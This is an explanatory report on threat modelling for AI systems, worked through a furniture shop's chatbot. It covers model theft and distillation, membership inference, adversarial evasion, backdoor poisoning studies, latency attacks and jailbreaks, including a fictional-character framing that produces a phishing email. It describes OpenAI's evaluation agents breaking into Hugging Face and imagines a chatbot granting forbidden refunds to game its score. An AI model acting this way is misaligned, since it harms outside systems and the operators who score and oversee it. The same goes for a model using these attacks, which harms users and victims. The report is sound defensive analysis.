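RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a customer has one chance in 1,000 of talking the chatbot into a forbidden refund, and 5,000 customers try. The chance that at least one of these amateurs succeeds is over 99%, though the expected loss is only five refunds, or €250 if each refund is at the €50 cap.

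The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts in the 2024 study agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The weaker agreement on the upper levels is awkward because defence gets very expensive there. The experts did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Capability levels also go out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people generally struggled to solve hacking exercises, and help from AI made no statistically significant difference. The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with little guidance. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20, compared with the OC1 budget of $1,000. Exercises are simpler than a real company's network, so this doesn't mean every amateur can now do what a criminal syndicate can.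 But a table published in 2024 probably underestimates what an attacker can do with $1,000.

For the refund tool, the staff might fill in the actor field with "customers who have an account and a real order, want money, will spend an evening trying to get it, know what other customers post online, and would mind if the shop identified them." This is one line longer than "fraudsters", but each part is specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

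### Who has attacked AI systems so far

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that during 2025 the group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hackers and influence operations it tracks. It did see companies and researchers around the world make frequent attempts at model extraction, also called distillation, in which someone puts many questions to a model and uses the answers to train another.

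Google identified one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

The February account describes state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using AI, but it is not evidence that states were attacking Gemini. An Iranian group, for instance, used Gemini to research people it wanted to deceive. These groups belong in a bank's threat landscape as people who might send its staff convincing emails.

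Google's next findings on theft, published on 8 September, cover a wider range of victims. According to SecurityBrief US, thieves took proprietary models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology. In one case, they stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom for not publishing them. In another, they took code, prompts and passwords or similar secrets from a company that generates media with AI, and tried to extort that company too. @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese account of the same findings, adds that such thefts increased in the second quarter of 2026 and that espionage groups also sought this material.

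This is consistent with the February account, which was about direct attacks on frontier models. A hospital's own model is a different target and usually easier to attack. It is also unclear whether the thieves in the healthcare case wanted the model in particular or copied everything on the server and found a model among the files. If they copied everything, the hospital should protect the server in the usual way and does not need to add a new kind of actor to its threat landscape.

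Distillation also seems to have grown. Google now regularly sees coordinated campaigns, and SecurityBrief US reports that some involve more than 100 million prompts, a thousand times the figure in the February example. The comparison is rough because the larger campaigns covered images, sound and video as well as text. @IT reports that attackers spread their prompts over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts.

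Google's November publications cover people who want to use a model rather than copy it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the theft of access to AI accounts and the underground markets for the stolen credentials. These thefts have left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Google had already noticed the trade by February. @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), which covers those earlier findings, explains that attackers need API keys to misuse language models on a large scale, so organisations with plenty of cloud computing become attractive targets.

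This is probably the most relevant point for the shop. A thief who wants its API key doesn't care about furniture, customers or refunds, and could use a dentist's key just as well. Holding less data can make the shop uninteresting to fraudsters who want addresses, but not to this thief. The shop can, however, limit how much anyone can spend with the key.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) opens by describing attackers' move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. This change in tools may raise the capability level in existing entries, but it doesn't by itself add an attack on anyone's AI.

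### The distillation campaigns

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The models they copied from include versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object that these companies used it on restricted models, in breach of the terms of use, and made it the core of their development strategy.

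The companies allegedly reached the models through ordinary interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide users' identities, and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies believe the copying makes development faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

These actors are hard to classify. The companies are competitors, and their apparent objective is a better product, but the agencies add that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what its companies are doing without ordering it, paying for it or lending them its intelligence services. If the state only knows, a US developer faces well-funded companies that want answers from its model, and the developer can watch for suspicious accounts and limit what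 they get. If the state takes part, the companies might also get help from people who can recruit an employee or intercept communications. A careful entry would call the actors competitors, record the agencies' judgement as evidence, and state what would change the classification, such as proof that the state had given the companies stolen credentials.

The advisory is strong evidence that three agencies with access to secret intelligence believe the campaigns took place. But the agencies work for one side in a technological rivalry, and some of the advisory's details seem inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. It dates R1 to early 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. This possible error doesn't undermine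 the general accusation, but it is a reason not to present the list of models as established fact in a threat landscape.

Whether distillation counts as an attack depends on whose threat landscape it is. For the developer, it means losing something that was very expensive to make. Google points out that distillation does not typically put average users at risk, since it doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the service they use, so the shop can leave it out of its landscape.

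### What each observer can see

Google can see the prompts that people send to Gemini, and it learns about break-ins elsewhere when its subsidiary Mandiant investigates them. It can't see prompts sent to Claude or GPT. It also can't see what users do with Gemini's answers, so it has to infer from the pattern of questions that someone is using them to train a model. The other developers have the same problem with their own services. This is one reason the NSA, CISA and the FBI want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records. A campaign spread across several of them may look like ordinary business to each.

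A supplier has an even narrower view of the shop, since it sees requests arriving under the shop's key but may not know which customer typed each one. The shop sees the conversations and orders but can't tell whether the same person is trying the same trick on 50 other retailers.

Google's statement that it saw no direct attack by tracked state groups also covers only the groups it tracks, so it would miss an intelligence service that used new accounts and left no familiar traces. The investigated break-ins have the opposite bias, since they come from victims who noticed something and called for help. Companies that sell both AI and security also have commercial reasons to describe the attacks they stopped, and less reason to discuss those they missed. These observations are better evidence that a group attacks AI systems than that it doesn't, and how far they support a forecast is a separate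 question.

### Can an AI agent be a threat actor?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and press coverage from the time put the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

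No person appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the entry's actor field is hard to fill in. At least three answers are defensible.

One option is to give AI agents their own class of threat actor. From Hugging Face's position, the intruder had an objective, plenty of resources, broad technical knowledge and no obvious fear of prosecution. It had no use of its own for money or publicity. An investigator with only ENISA's list would have looked for a criminal group or a state, and might have wrongly expected a ransom demand. A separate class would also remind analysts that one operator can start hundreds of copies of an agent at once. RAND's levels would still work, because they compare an operation to what a given number of people could do, whether or not people carry it out.

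Critics of a separate class for AI agents can object that "willing" is a strange word for software. Agents pursue a goal because of how a company trained them and what it asked them to do. A different model, or the same model with a new instruction, may behave quite differently, which makes "AI agents" a poor class for prediction. The label may also understate the operator's responsibility. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid the problem by treating AI systems as possible attack vectors (routes for an attack). For example, an internal coding assistant might show an employee material he has no right to see, or an adversary might poison a model's training data so that it leaks secrets later.

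Another answer is to treat the agent as an insider, because its operator has given it credentials, tools and network access, much as an employer equips a new employee. The usual precautions against insiders still apply, such as granting only the access the agent needs, keeping logs, and requiring a second approval for anything expensive. This approach is useful for the shop's refund tool, but vetting, contracts and the threat of dismissal have no effect on an agent. An operator can also deploy a hundred identical agents at once, which an employer can't do with people. The comparison also describes only OpenAI's side of the incident, because the agents were never insiders at Hugging Face.

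The remaining answer is to record a failure by the operator. OpenAI chose the task, ran the agents and was responsible for containing them. On this view, the incident belongs in a general list of risks, alongside equipment failures, and is assigned to someone who can fix it. The main advantage of this approach is that it keeps responsibility with people. It accounts less well for how an agent may respond to defences. Unlike a flood, an agent that is trying to complete a task may well look for another route when one is blocked. Hugging Face also had to deal with an intrusion, whoever was at fault.

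Stating whose system the entry covers resolves much of the disagreement. In Hugging Face's landscape, the agents are an outside actor operated by OpenAI. In OpenAI's, they are closer to insiders, and the failure to contain them also belongs in the list of operational risks. Both entries should record whether a person directed the agents. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a company, the criminal is the actor and the agent is a tool. If a customer tricks the shop's chatbot with a prompt injection, the customer is the actor and the chatbot is part of the attack path. An agent needs its own entry only when nobody directed it to do the harm or tricked it into doing so.

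One incident is weak evidence of how often that will happen, and OpenAI had deliberately given these agents hacking tasks. The incident is no reason to expect a furniture shop's chatbot to attack other systems. It is easier to imagine the chatbot breaking the shop's rules to improve its score. Suppose the shop scores it on how quickly it ends complaints. The chatbot might start granting forbidden refunds because refunds end complaints, without any customer tricking it or employee telling it to. The staff could list the chatbot as an actor, an insider or a fault in the scoring, as long as the entry names the person who can change the score.

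## Attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability

The actor field of a threat entry records who would attack and what they want, and the dimension field records what the owner would lose. For example, two customers could type almost the same words into the shop's chat window, one hoping to get a stranger's address and the other an undeserved refund. The first attack would reveal confidential information, and the second would cost the shop €50. The staff would need different tests to find out how likely each loss is.

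### NIST's attacker objectives

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. It treats predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, separately from generative ones such as chatbots, but three attacker objectives apply to both. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information from the system. For generative systems, NIST adds a fourth objective, misuse, which has more to do with safety.

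NIST uses "privacy compromise" where most security taxonomies use "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy" for two kinds of loss, and NIST's heading covers both. A developer loses a trade secret if a rival works out the weights of its model. A patient loses privacy if someone works out from a clinic's model that her data was used to train it, even if no file has left the clinic.

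"Privacy" may lead a reader to think only of personal data and forget the model, while "confidentiality" can wrongly suggest that somebody has copied a file. Confidentiality is probably the better heading for a threat landscape, because the organisation's other security documents already use it, but each entry should name the information that would leak. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, distinguishes five kinds of information: the model, its training data, information about the application (such as its hidden instructions), what users type in, and internal data the application can reach. The addresses in the shop's order database are internal data, which a fraudster could get through the lookup tool even if the model had never seen an address in training.

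### Confidentiality

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see the data, prompts and weights can see them. Encrypting everything during training does not guarantee this, because the finished model's answers may still reveal information.

Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose the clinic trained its model on 1,000 patients with a rare disease, to predict who would respond to a drug. An attacker who finds out that someone was in the data also learns her diagnosis.

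The attack works because training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on the records in the training data. A patient's record in that data will therefore tend to have a lower loss than a similar patient's record outside it. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the loss for one record and checks whether it falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training records.

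That method fails for patients who are easy to predict, because their loss is low whether or not their records were in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more careful method called LiRA, in which the attacker trains stand-in models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the clinic's model resembles. Suppose the models trained with a woman's record give her true outcome an average score of about 4 and the others an average of about 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A score of 4 from the clinic's model is then about seven times (e²) as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not.

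To measure how bad the leak is, a tester needs people whose status is known. The clinic could run the attack on its 1,000 patients and on 10,000 other people, and set the threshold so that only ten of the others pass, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 50 of the patients pass at the same threshold, the true-positive rate is 5%. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would identify 0.1% of the patients, or one person, so the attack identifies 50 times as many patients as guessing would.

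The tester fixes a low false-positive rate because average accuracy would hide the problem. With patients and non-patients weighted equally, the same attack is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, yet 50 of the 60 people it flags in this test are patients. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on which names they check. Someone who checks a million names that include the 1,000 patients can expect about 50 correct hits and 999 wrong ones. An employer who already suspects three people would learn much more from a hit.

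The clinic can also limit the leak in advance with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. With the basic form of differential privacy, an attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, where ε is a number the clinic chooses. With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can identify at most 0.27% of the patients. Small values of ε make models less accurate, so organisations often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. At that value e^ε is over 300 million, so the formula sets no useful limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The real protection may be much better than the formula guarantees, but the only way to find out is to run attacks and measure how often they succeed.

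In training-data extraction, an attacker gets training records out of a generative model, whereas membership inference only checks whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Models memorise some of their training text, so an attacker can generate a lot of output and use membership inference to pick out the passages that are probably copies.

The shop would face this threat if it adapted a model using old customer chats. To measure it, the staff could add 100 invented customers with invented addresses to the chats before training, then count how many of those addresses testers can extract from the model. Researchers call such records canaries. The staff need a known list to check against because language models also make up plausible addresses, and revealing one that belongs to nobody is not a breach. If the testers recover none, that suggests records that appear once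 are hard to extract, but the address of a real customer who complained in 30 separate chats might be much easier.

An attacker may also want to copy the model through its API, as in the distillation campaigns that US agencies attribute to Chinese companies. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact model extraction is impossible in general. One reason is that rearranging a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the answers, so an attacker cannot recover the original arrangement from any number of answers. This gives the owner little protection, because a copy that does the same work would serve the attacker just as well.

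The success of an extraction attack therefore depends on how closely the copy's behaviour matches the original's, and across how many questions. A tester can give both models the same new tasks and compare their scores, or count how often they give the same answer, including the same wrong answer. A company that wants a cheap product cares mostly about the score. Somebody who wants to practise on the copy before attacking the original needs the mistakes to match as well. Extraction is often preparation for a later attack, and the threat entry should then name that attack as the objective.

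### Integrity

An AI system has integrity if nobody has altered or steered its data, model or outputs without authorization. A wrong answer alone is not a breach, because every model makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Measuring an integrity attack therefore requires comparing how the system behaves with and without the attack.

Imagine that the shop adds an image model that looks at customers' photos and approves refunds for damaged furniture. A customer with an undamaged table changes the photo so slightly that a person would notice nothing, and the model now reports a crack. This is evasion, an attack on a finished model through its input. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for a change δ to the photo x that solves the following problem:

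maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer ("undamaged"), and L is the loss, so a high L means the model is badly wrong. The bound ε limits how much any pixel's brightness may change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the altered photo looks the same to a person. The bound keeps "undamaged" the correct answer. Without it, the attacker could submit a photo of a different, broken table, and the model would be right to report damage.

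An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, make a small change, and repeat while staying within the bound. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can try variations of the photo and see how the answers change. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also prepare the photo on a different model. It often works on the shop's model too, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

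The usual measure is the attack's success rate on inputs the model originally handled correctly. If the shop's model rejects 90 of 100 photos of undamaged furniture, and bounded changes get 36 of those 90 approved, the success rate is 40%. This figure means little unless it is reported with the bound, the number of queries and what the attacker knew. It's also only a minimum, because a cleverer attacker might do better. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that passed their inventors' tests, and one team broke 13.

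Attackers outside the laboratory seldom use these methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including face recognition, with methods such as masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. The customer with the undamaged table could draw a crack on it with a pencil. A test with a small bound would not cover that, so the shop should test drawn cracks too.

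In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and the harm appears later. The documented cases mostly involve systems that keep learning from the public. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its release in 2016 after users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. If a shop's chatbot reads a hostile product review while answering, the attack is prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because the review doesn't change the model's weights.

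The most worrying form of poisoning is the backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is a huge amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination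 three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250, the rise was more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed the 0.1% assumed in earlier work would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

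Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German at a trigger, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they trained a finished model on poisoned examples mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. They attribute this to larger models learning from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned data.

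The experiment tested much less than people often claim when they cite it as proof that 250 documents can poison any model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them collected and past any filters. More training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

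Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can make an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. In the largest model, a trigger that can occur in ordinary work succeeded for 92.7% of test prompts, while a rare string that an attacker would have to plant succeeded for 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned agents on standard tests.

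Those success rates count a prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Even 8% is alarming for an agent that encounters the trigger every day. The experiment also used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at the lowest dose, about 500,000 tokens, so the two results are closer than they look from the headline percentages.

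The shop can't inspect its supplier's training data, and testing the chatbot would be very unlikely to reveal unknown triggers. It can still limit what a backdoored model could do, because the checks on the refund tool apply to bad requests whatever their cause.

### Availability

Availability means that the system answers in time and at an affordable cost when authorised users need it. An attacker can overwhelm a chatbot with traffic, just as they can a website. AI systems also allow a less noticeable attack, in which a few normal-looking requests each require an enormous amount of computation.

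*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys latency attacks and traces most of them to one mechanism. Some stage of the system has a workload that depends on the input, and the attacker finds an input that increases it. For example, a language model generates its answer one token at a time, so an input that delays the end of the answer increases computing time and expense. Limits on the number or size of requests may not help, because the attacker may need only one short request.

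Reasoning models are especially exposed because they write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed decoy problems in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a user's question. The model worked through the decoy and then answered the user's question, usually correctly. On three sets of test questions, the attack increased the number of reasoning tokens 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold.

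In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a question about the first human landing on Mars took 384 tokens normally and 10,624 under attack. They give the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, as $270 per million output tokens, which would raise the price of the question from 10 cents to $2.87. Providers often hide the reasoning, and the answer is still right, so the customer has no reason to complain and the shop may learn of the attack from its bill. Someone who planted a decoy in one review of a popular sofa could make every question about that sofa expensive.

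These factors count tokens, and a token count is only a rough guide to delay. Gu and colleagues give an example from vision systems for cars, where an attack increased the number of candidate objects the software had to sort through from 101 to about 19,000. That is 188 times as many, but the total processing time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, or 2.7 times. They recommend dividing the cost of the attack input by the median cost of comparable ordinary inputs on the same model, settings and hardware:

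amplification = cost of the attack input ÷ median cost of matched ordinary inputs

Resource use can be measured in tokens, seconds or energy, as long as the report states which. Factors from different studies are hard to compare even when they measure the same thing. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) presents a denial-of-service attack on reasoning models and criticises earlier methods for using gibberish-like prompts that are easy to filter out. According to Gu and colleagues, a single innocuous-looking prompt of this kind has reportedly triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. When Kumar and colleagues tried the same attack on OpenAI's o1 model in their own set-up, it increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.12. Their own method achieved a factor of 14.6, but the setting suited it. The shop could not learn much about its own chatbot from either figure.

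The shop also needs to know how the extra work affects other customers. Suppose its contract covers enough computing for 100 ordinary questions a minute, and customers ask 80. If one question in 20 now takes 13 times the work, the average question takes 1.6 times as much, and the limit falls to about 62 a minute. A queue forms and keeps growing, so people who asked about delivery times wait too. The average delay can hide the problem at first, so Gu and colleagues recommend also reporting the delay that the slowest 5% and 1% of requests exceed, and the number of useful answers completed per second.

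Capping the tokens per answer slows the queue's growth, but some customers may then get an incomplete answer or none. The shop has to decide between the two, and it might well choose to cut off the occasional long answer, since a furniture question rarely needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

A thief who has the shop's API key can also use up its capacity by running their own work on the shop's account, without slowing any individual answer. If the shop has a monthly limit of €600 and the thief spends €550 in the first three days, the chatbot stops before the week is over. Without a limit, the chatbot keeps working and the shop pays for the thief's usage.

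The staff can measure the theft by comparing the supplier's record of usage with the shop's own log of conversations. Suppose the supplier charges for 90 million tokens and the log accounts for 12 million. A thief may have used the other 78 million, but a decoy in a review could produce the same gap if the log leaves out hidden reasoning. Comparing the number of requests in the two records helps to tell these cases apart, because a thief's requests won't appear in the shop's log, while a decoy adds tokens to requests that do.

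### Choosing the primary property

Many attacks breach more than one property. A fraudster who gets strangers' addresses from a shop's chatbot breaches integrity by steering the model, then confidentiality by reading the addresses. Listing the attack under both headings counts one threat twice in the shop's totals, but if staff choose a single heading by instinct, they may file the same attack in different places.

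A workable rule is that the primary property is the one whose loss gives the actor what they want, and any others affected are secondary. Analysts can test the choice by imagining that the attack succeeds in every respect except one. If the fraudster steers the chatbot but sees no addresses, he has nothing to sell, so confidentiality is primary.

| Attack | What the actor wants | Primary property | Secondary |
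|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster gets addresses from the chatbot | Addresses to use in a scam | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| Customer alters a photo of a table | An undeserved refund | Integrity | None |
| Rival plants a decoy problem in a review | A slow, expensive chatbot | Availability | Integrity |
| Thief runs their own work on the shop's API key | Computing that someone else pays for | Availability | Confidentiality of the key |
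| Saboteur poisons a model so that a trigger produces gibberish | A service that fails on demand | Availability | Integrity |
| Criminal poisons a model so that a trigger runs a command | Control of the user's computer | Integrity | Confidentiality and availability, depending on the command |

The attacks in the last two rows use the same technique but have different primary properties. Some engineers would rather classify by technique and put all poisoning under integrity, so that nobody needs to guess at motives. But anyone preparing for a service that fails on demand would then find that threat listed with attacks that cause wrong answers. When the staff can't tell what an actor wants, they can choose the property whose loss would hurt the shop most and mark the choice as provisional. If the actor plausibly wants two things, the shop needs two entries.

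The rule does not depend on severity. A thief who wants the API key for its computing power may cost the shop €600, while the secondary breach may be worse because the same password opens the order database. The secondary column helps people notice such breaches.

People who write entries tend to stop at the first property they think of. The guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues is a useful check because it links 11 types of attack to 11 impacts. It lists attacks separately from impacts because one technique can serve several objectives. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's taxonomy, which sorts by system and objective, has three identifiers for model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model directly. In their mapping, model poisoning appears once, with links to leaked training data, misleading explanations of the model's decisions, and wasted computing. An analyst who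 had filed it under integrity alone would see that it can also affect confidentiality and availability.

It is safer to start from the attack than from the impact. For leaked training data, the guide's list by impact has only one family of attacks, which includes membership inference and extraction. Its list by attack also links model poisoning, data poisoning and hostile fine-tuning (further training by an attacker) to that leak, so someone who looked up only the leak would miss those three.

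The guide also has gaps. It links data poisoning to leaks and malfunction but not to loss of availability. However, NIST lists poisoning under availability, and the 250-document experiment planted a backdoor designed to deny service. The guide also leaves out ordinary break-ins, such as the stolen API key, because it assumes the usual protections against unauthorised access are in place. The shop has to add the stolen key from its own drawing of the system.

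## Adding safety and compliance

Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the state of a system and its information, but an attacker can leave all three intact and still use the system to hurt someone. Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot which cleaning products he should never mix on his new sofa, then mixes them outside a neighbour's door. The chatbot revealed no secrets, nobody tampered with it, and it stayed online. Its answer was also correct, and would make most people who asked that question safer.

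Harm of this kind falls under the safety dimension. A system is safe if it does not harm people, property or the environment, and a threat entry covers harm that an adversary causes. The asset in a safety entry is often someone who has never used the system, such as the neighbour, so staff who look only at components and customers will probably overlook that person.

### Manipulated inputs and prohibited help

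An attacker can cause physical harm by manipulating the images or text a system receives. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes, and others that made a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In the second case, the attacker changes the sign's appearance, the camera captures it accurately, and the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The car's control software then gets no signal from the model to brake at the junction.

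A chatbot can also cause physical harm if people act on its answers. The shop sells a tall bookcase that buyers must fix to the wall. Someone could post a review with hidden instructions for the chatbot to tell customers that the wall bracket is optional, and an unsecured bookcase could then fall on a child.

The number of people at risk depends on more than the manipulation's success rate. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong advice in 30 of 100 test chats, one buyer in five asks about the bracket, and one in ten of those who get the wrong advice believes it over the printed instructions. Then 0.6% of buyers (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) leave the bookcase loose because of the attack. The staff can get the first number from a test and the second from the chat logs, but they would have to guess the third.

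An attacker can also ask a model for help that its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt that gets past such a restriction is a jailbreak. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the two main defences. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they filter its inputs and outputs. Neither is reliable, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and the model may answer the same request differently each time.

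Some jailbreaks are very simple. Rescorla cites researchers who got past several models' restrictions by rewriting requests as poems. In another example, the user asks the model to describe a persuasive character in a novel who works for a ticket company, then asks what marketing campaigns he might be working on. Finally, the user has the character write to Alice, offering her exclusive concert tickets if she emails her credit card details. The result is a usable phishing email, and any harm falls on the recipient.

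In recent covert tests, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four AI services. This result is coarse because it counts services, and measuring how hard a jailbreak is requires the success rate per attempt. Even a low rate may not offer much protection. If each new wording has an independent 2% chance of working, someone who tries 35 of them has about an even chance of success.

Testers should also check whether the answer would help an attacker who already has a search engine, and how often the model refuses innocent questions. If the shop stopped its chatbot from discussing dangerous mixtures at all, customers who want to clean a sofa safely would lose a useful warning.

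### NIST's misuse objective

NIST's taxonomy classifies jailbreaks under an attacker objective called misuse enablement. The attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as hidden instructions or training to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues argue that the same techniques often work whether the user wants malware or hate speech, so their taxonomy treats these misuses together instead of listing each kind that developers want to prevent.

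That keeps the taxonomy short, but it makes misuse depend on what the owner has restricted. If the shop never told its chatbot to avoid questions about chemicals, the man who attacked his neighbour did not get around any restriction. The same problem applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rescorla points out that users can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, and that copies with the refusals removed are already widely available. Someone who downloads one of these copies has no restrictions to get around but can do just as much harm.

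NIST also applies the misuse objective only to generative systems. The altered stop sign remains an integrity violation, because the attacker made a predictive model give the wrong answer. A landscape that used only NIST's objectives as headings would put a jailbreak under misuse and a car crash under integrity, so readers couldn't find all the threats to people in one place.

### Cisco's 19 objectives

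In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) try to cover both security and safety. Their taxonomy has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Some objectives are familiar, such as model theft and availability abuse. Four bear directly on safety: jailbreak, harmful or inaccurate content, attacks on sensors and physical systems, and misuse of the system for purposes such as fraud. Compliance is not one of the 19 objectives, although Chang and colleagues relate the framework to laws and standards.

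The framework is more useful for planning tests than NIST's single heading. It has five kinds of jailbreak and 25 categories of harmful content, which makes 125 combinations, and Chang and colleagues recommend testing whether jailbreaks can produce each category. The shop might choose four categories that matter to it, such as violence and unauthorised medical advice, which would leave 20 combinations. With 20 attempts at each, it would make 400 attempts in all.

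The framework is much less detailed on physical harm than on content. Its objective for sensors and physical systems has one technique with one subtechnique, which covers false audio and visual signals, while all 25 content categories are subtechniques of another objective. The framework would therefore be a good starting point for a chatbot but a poor one for a self-driving car.

The framework also doesn't always fit Chang and colleagues' definition of an objective as what an attacker wants to accomplish. Harmful content includes the subtechnique "Hallucinations / Misinformation", but a hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up, usually without anyone wanting it to. Jailbreak is listed as both an objective and a technique, although most people who jailbreak a model do it to get something else. The user who wants a phishing email could fall under jailbreak, harmful content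 or fraudulent use.

Anyone who borrows the labels should copy the names as well as the codes. OB-005 means system manipulation in the framework's main text, but in the appendix's full list it means persistence, an attacker's continued presence in a system. The comparison with other frameworks also deserves some scepticism, because Chang and colleagues chose the seven dimensions, from content safety to supply chain, and gave their own framework a "Yes" on all of them.

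### The dispute over the classical three

*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. The review, which Queen's University Belfast carried out for the British government, considers only risks from attackers with malicious intent and leaves out safety, reliability and bias.

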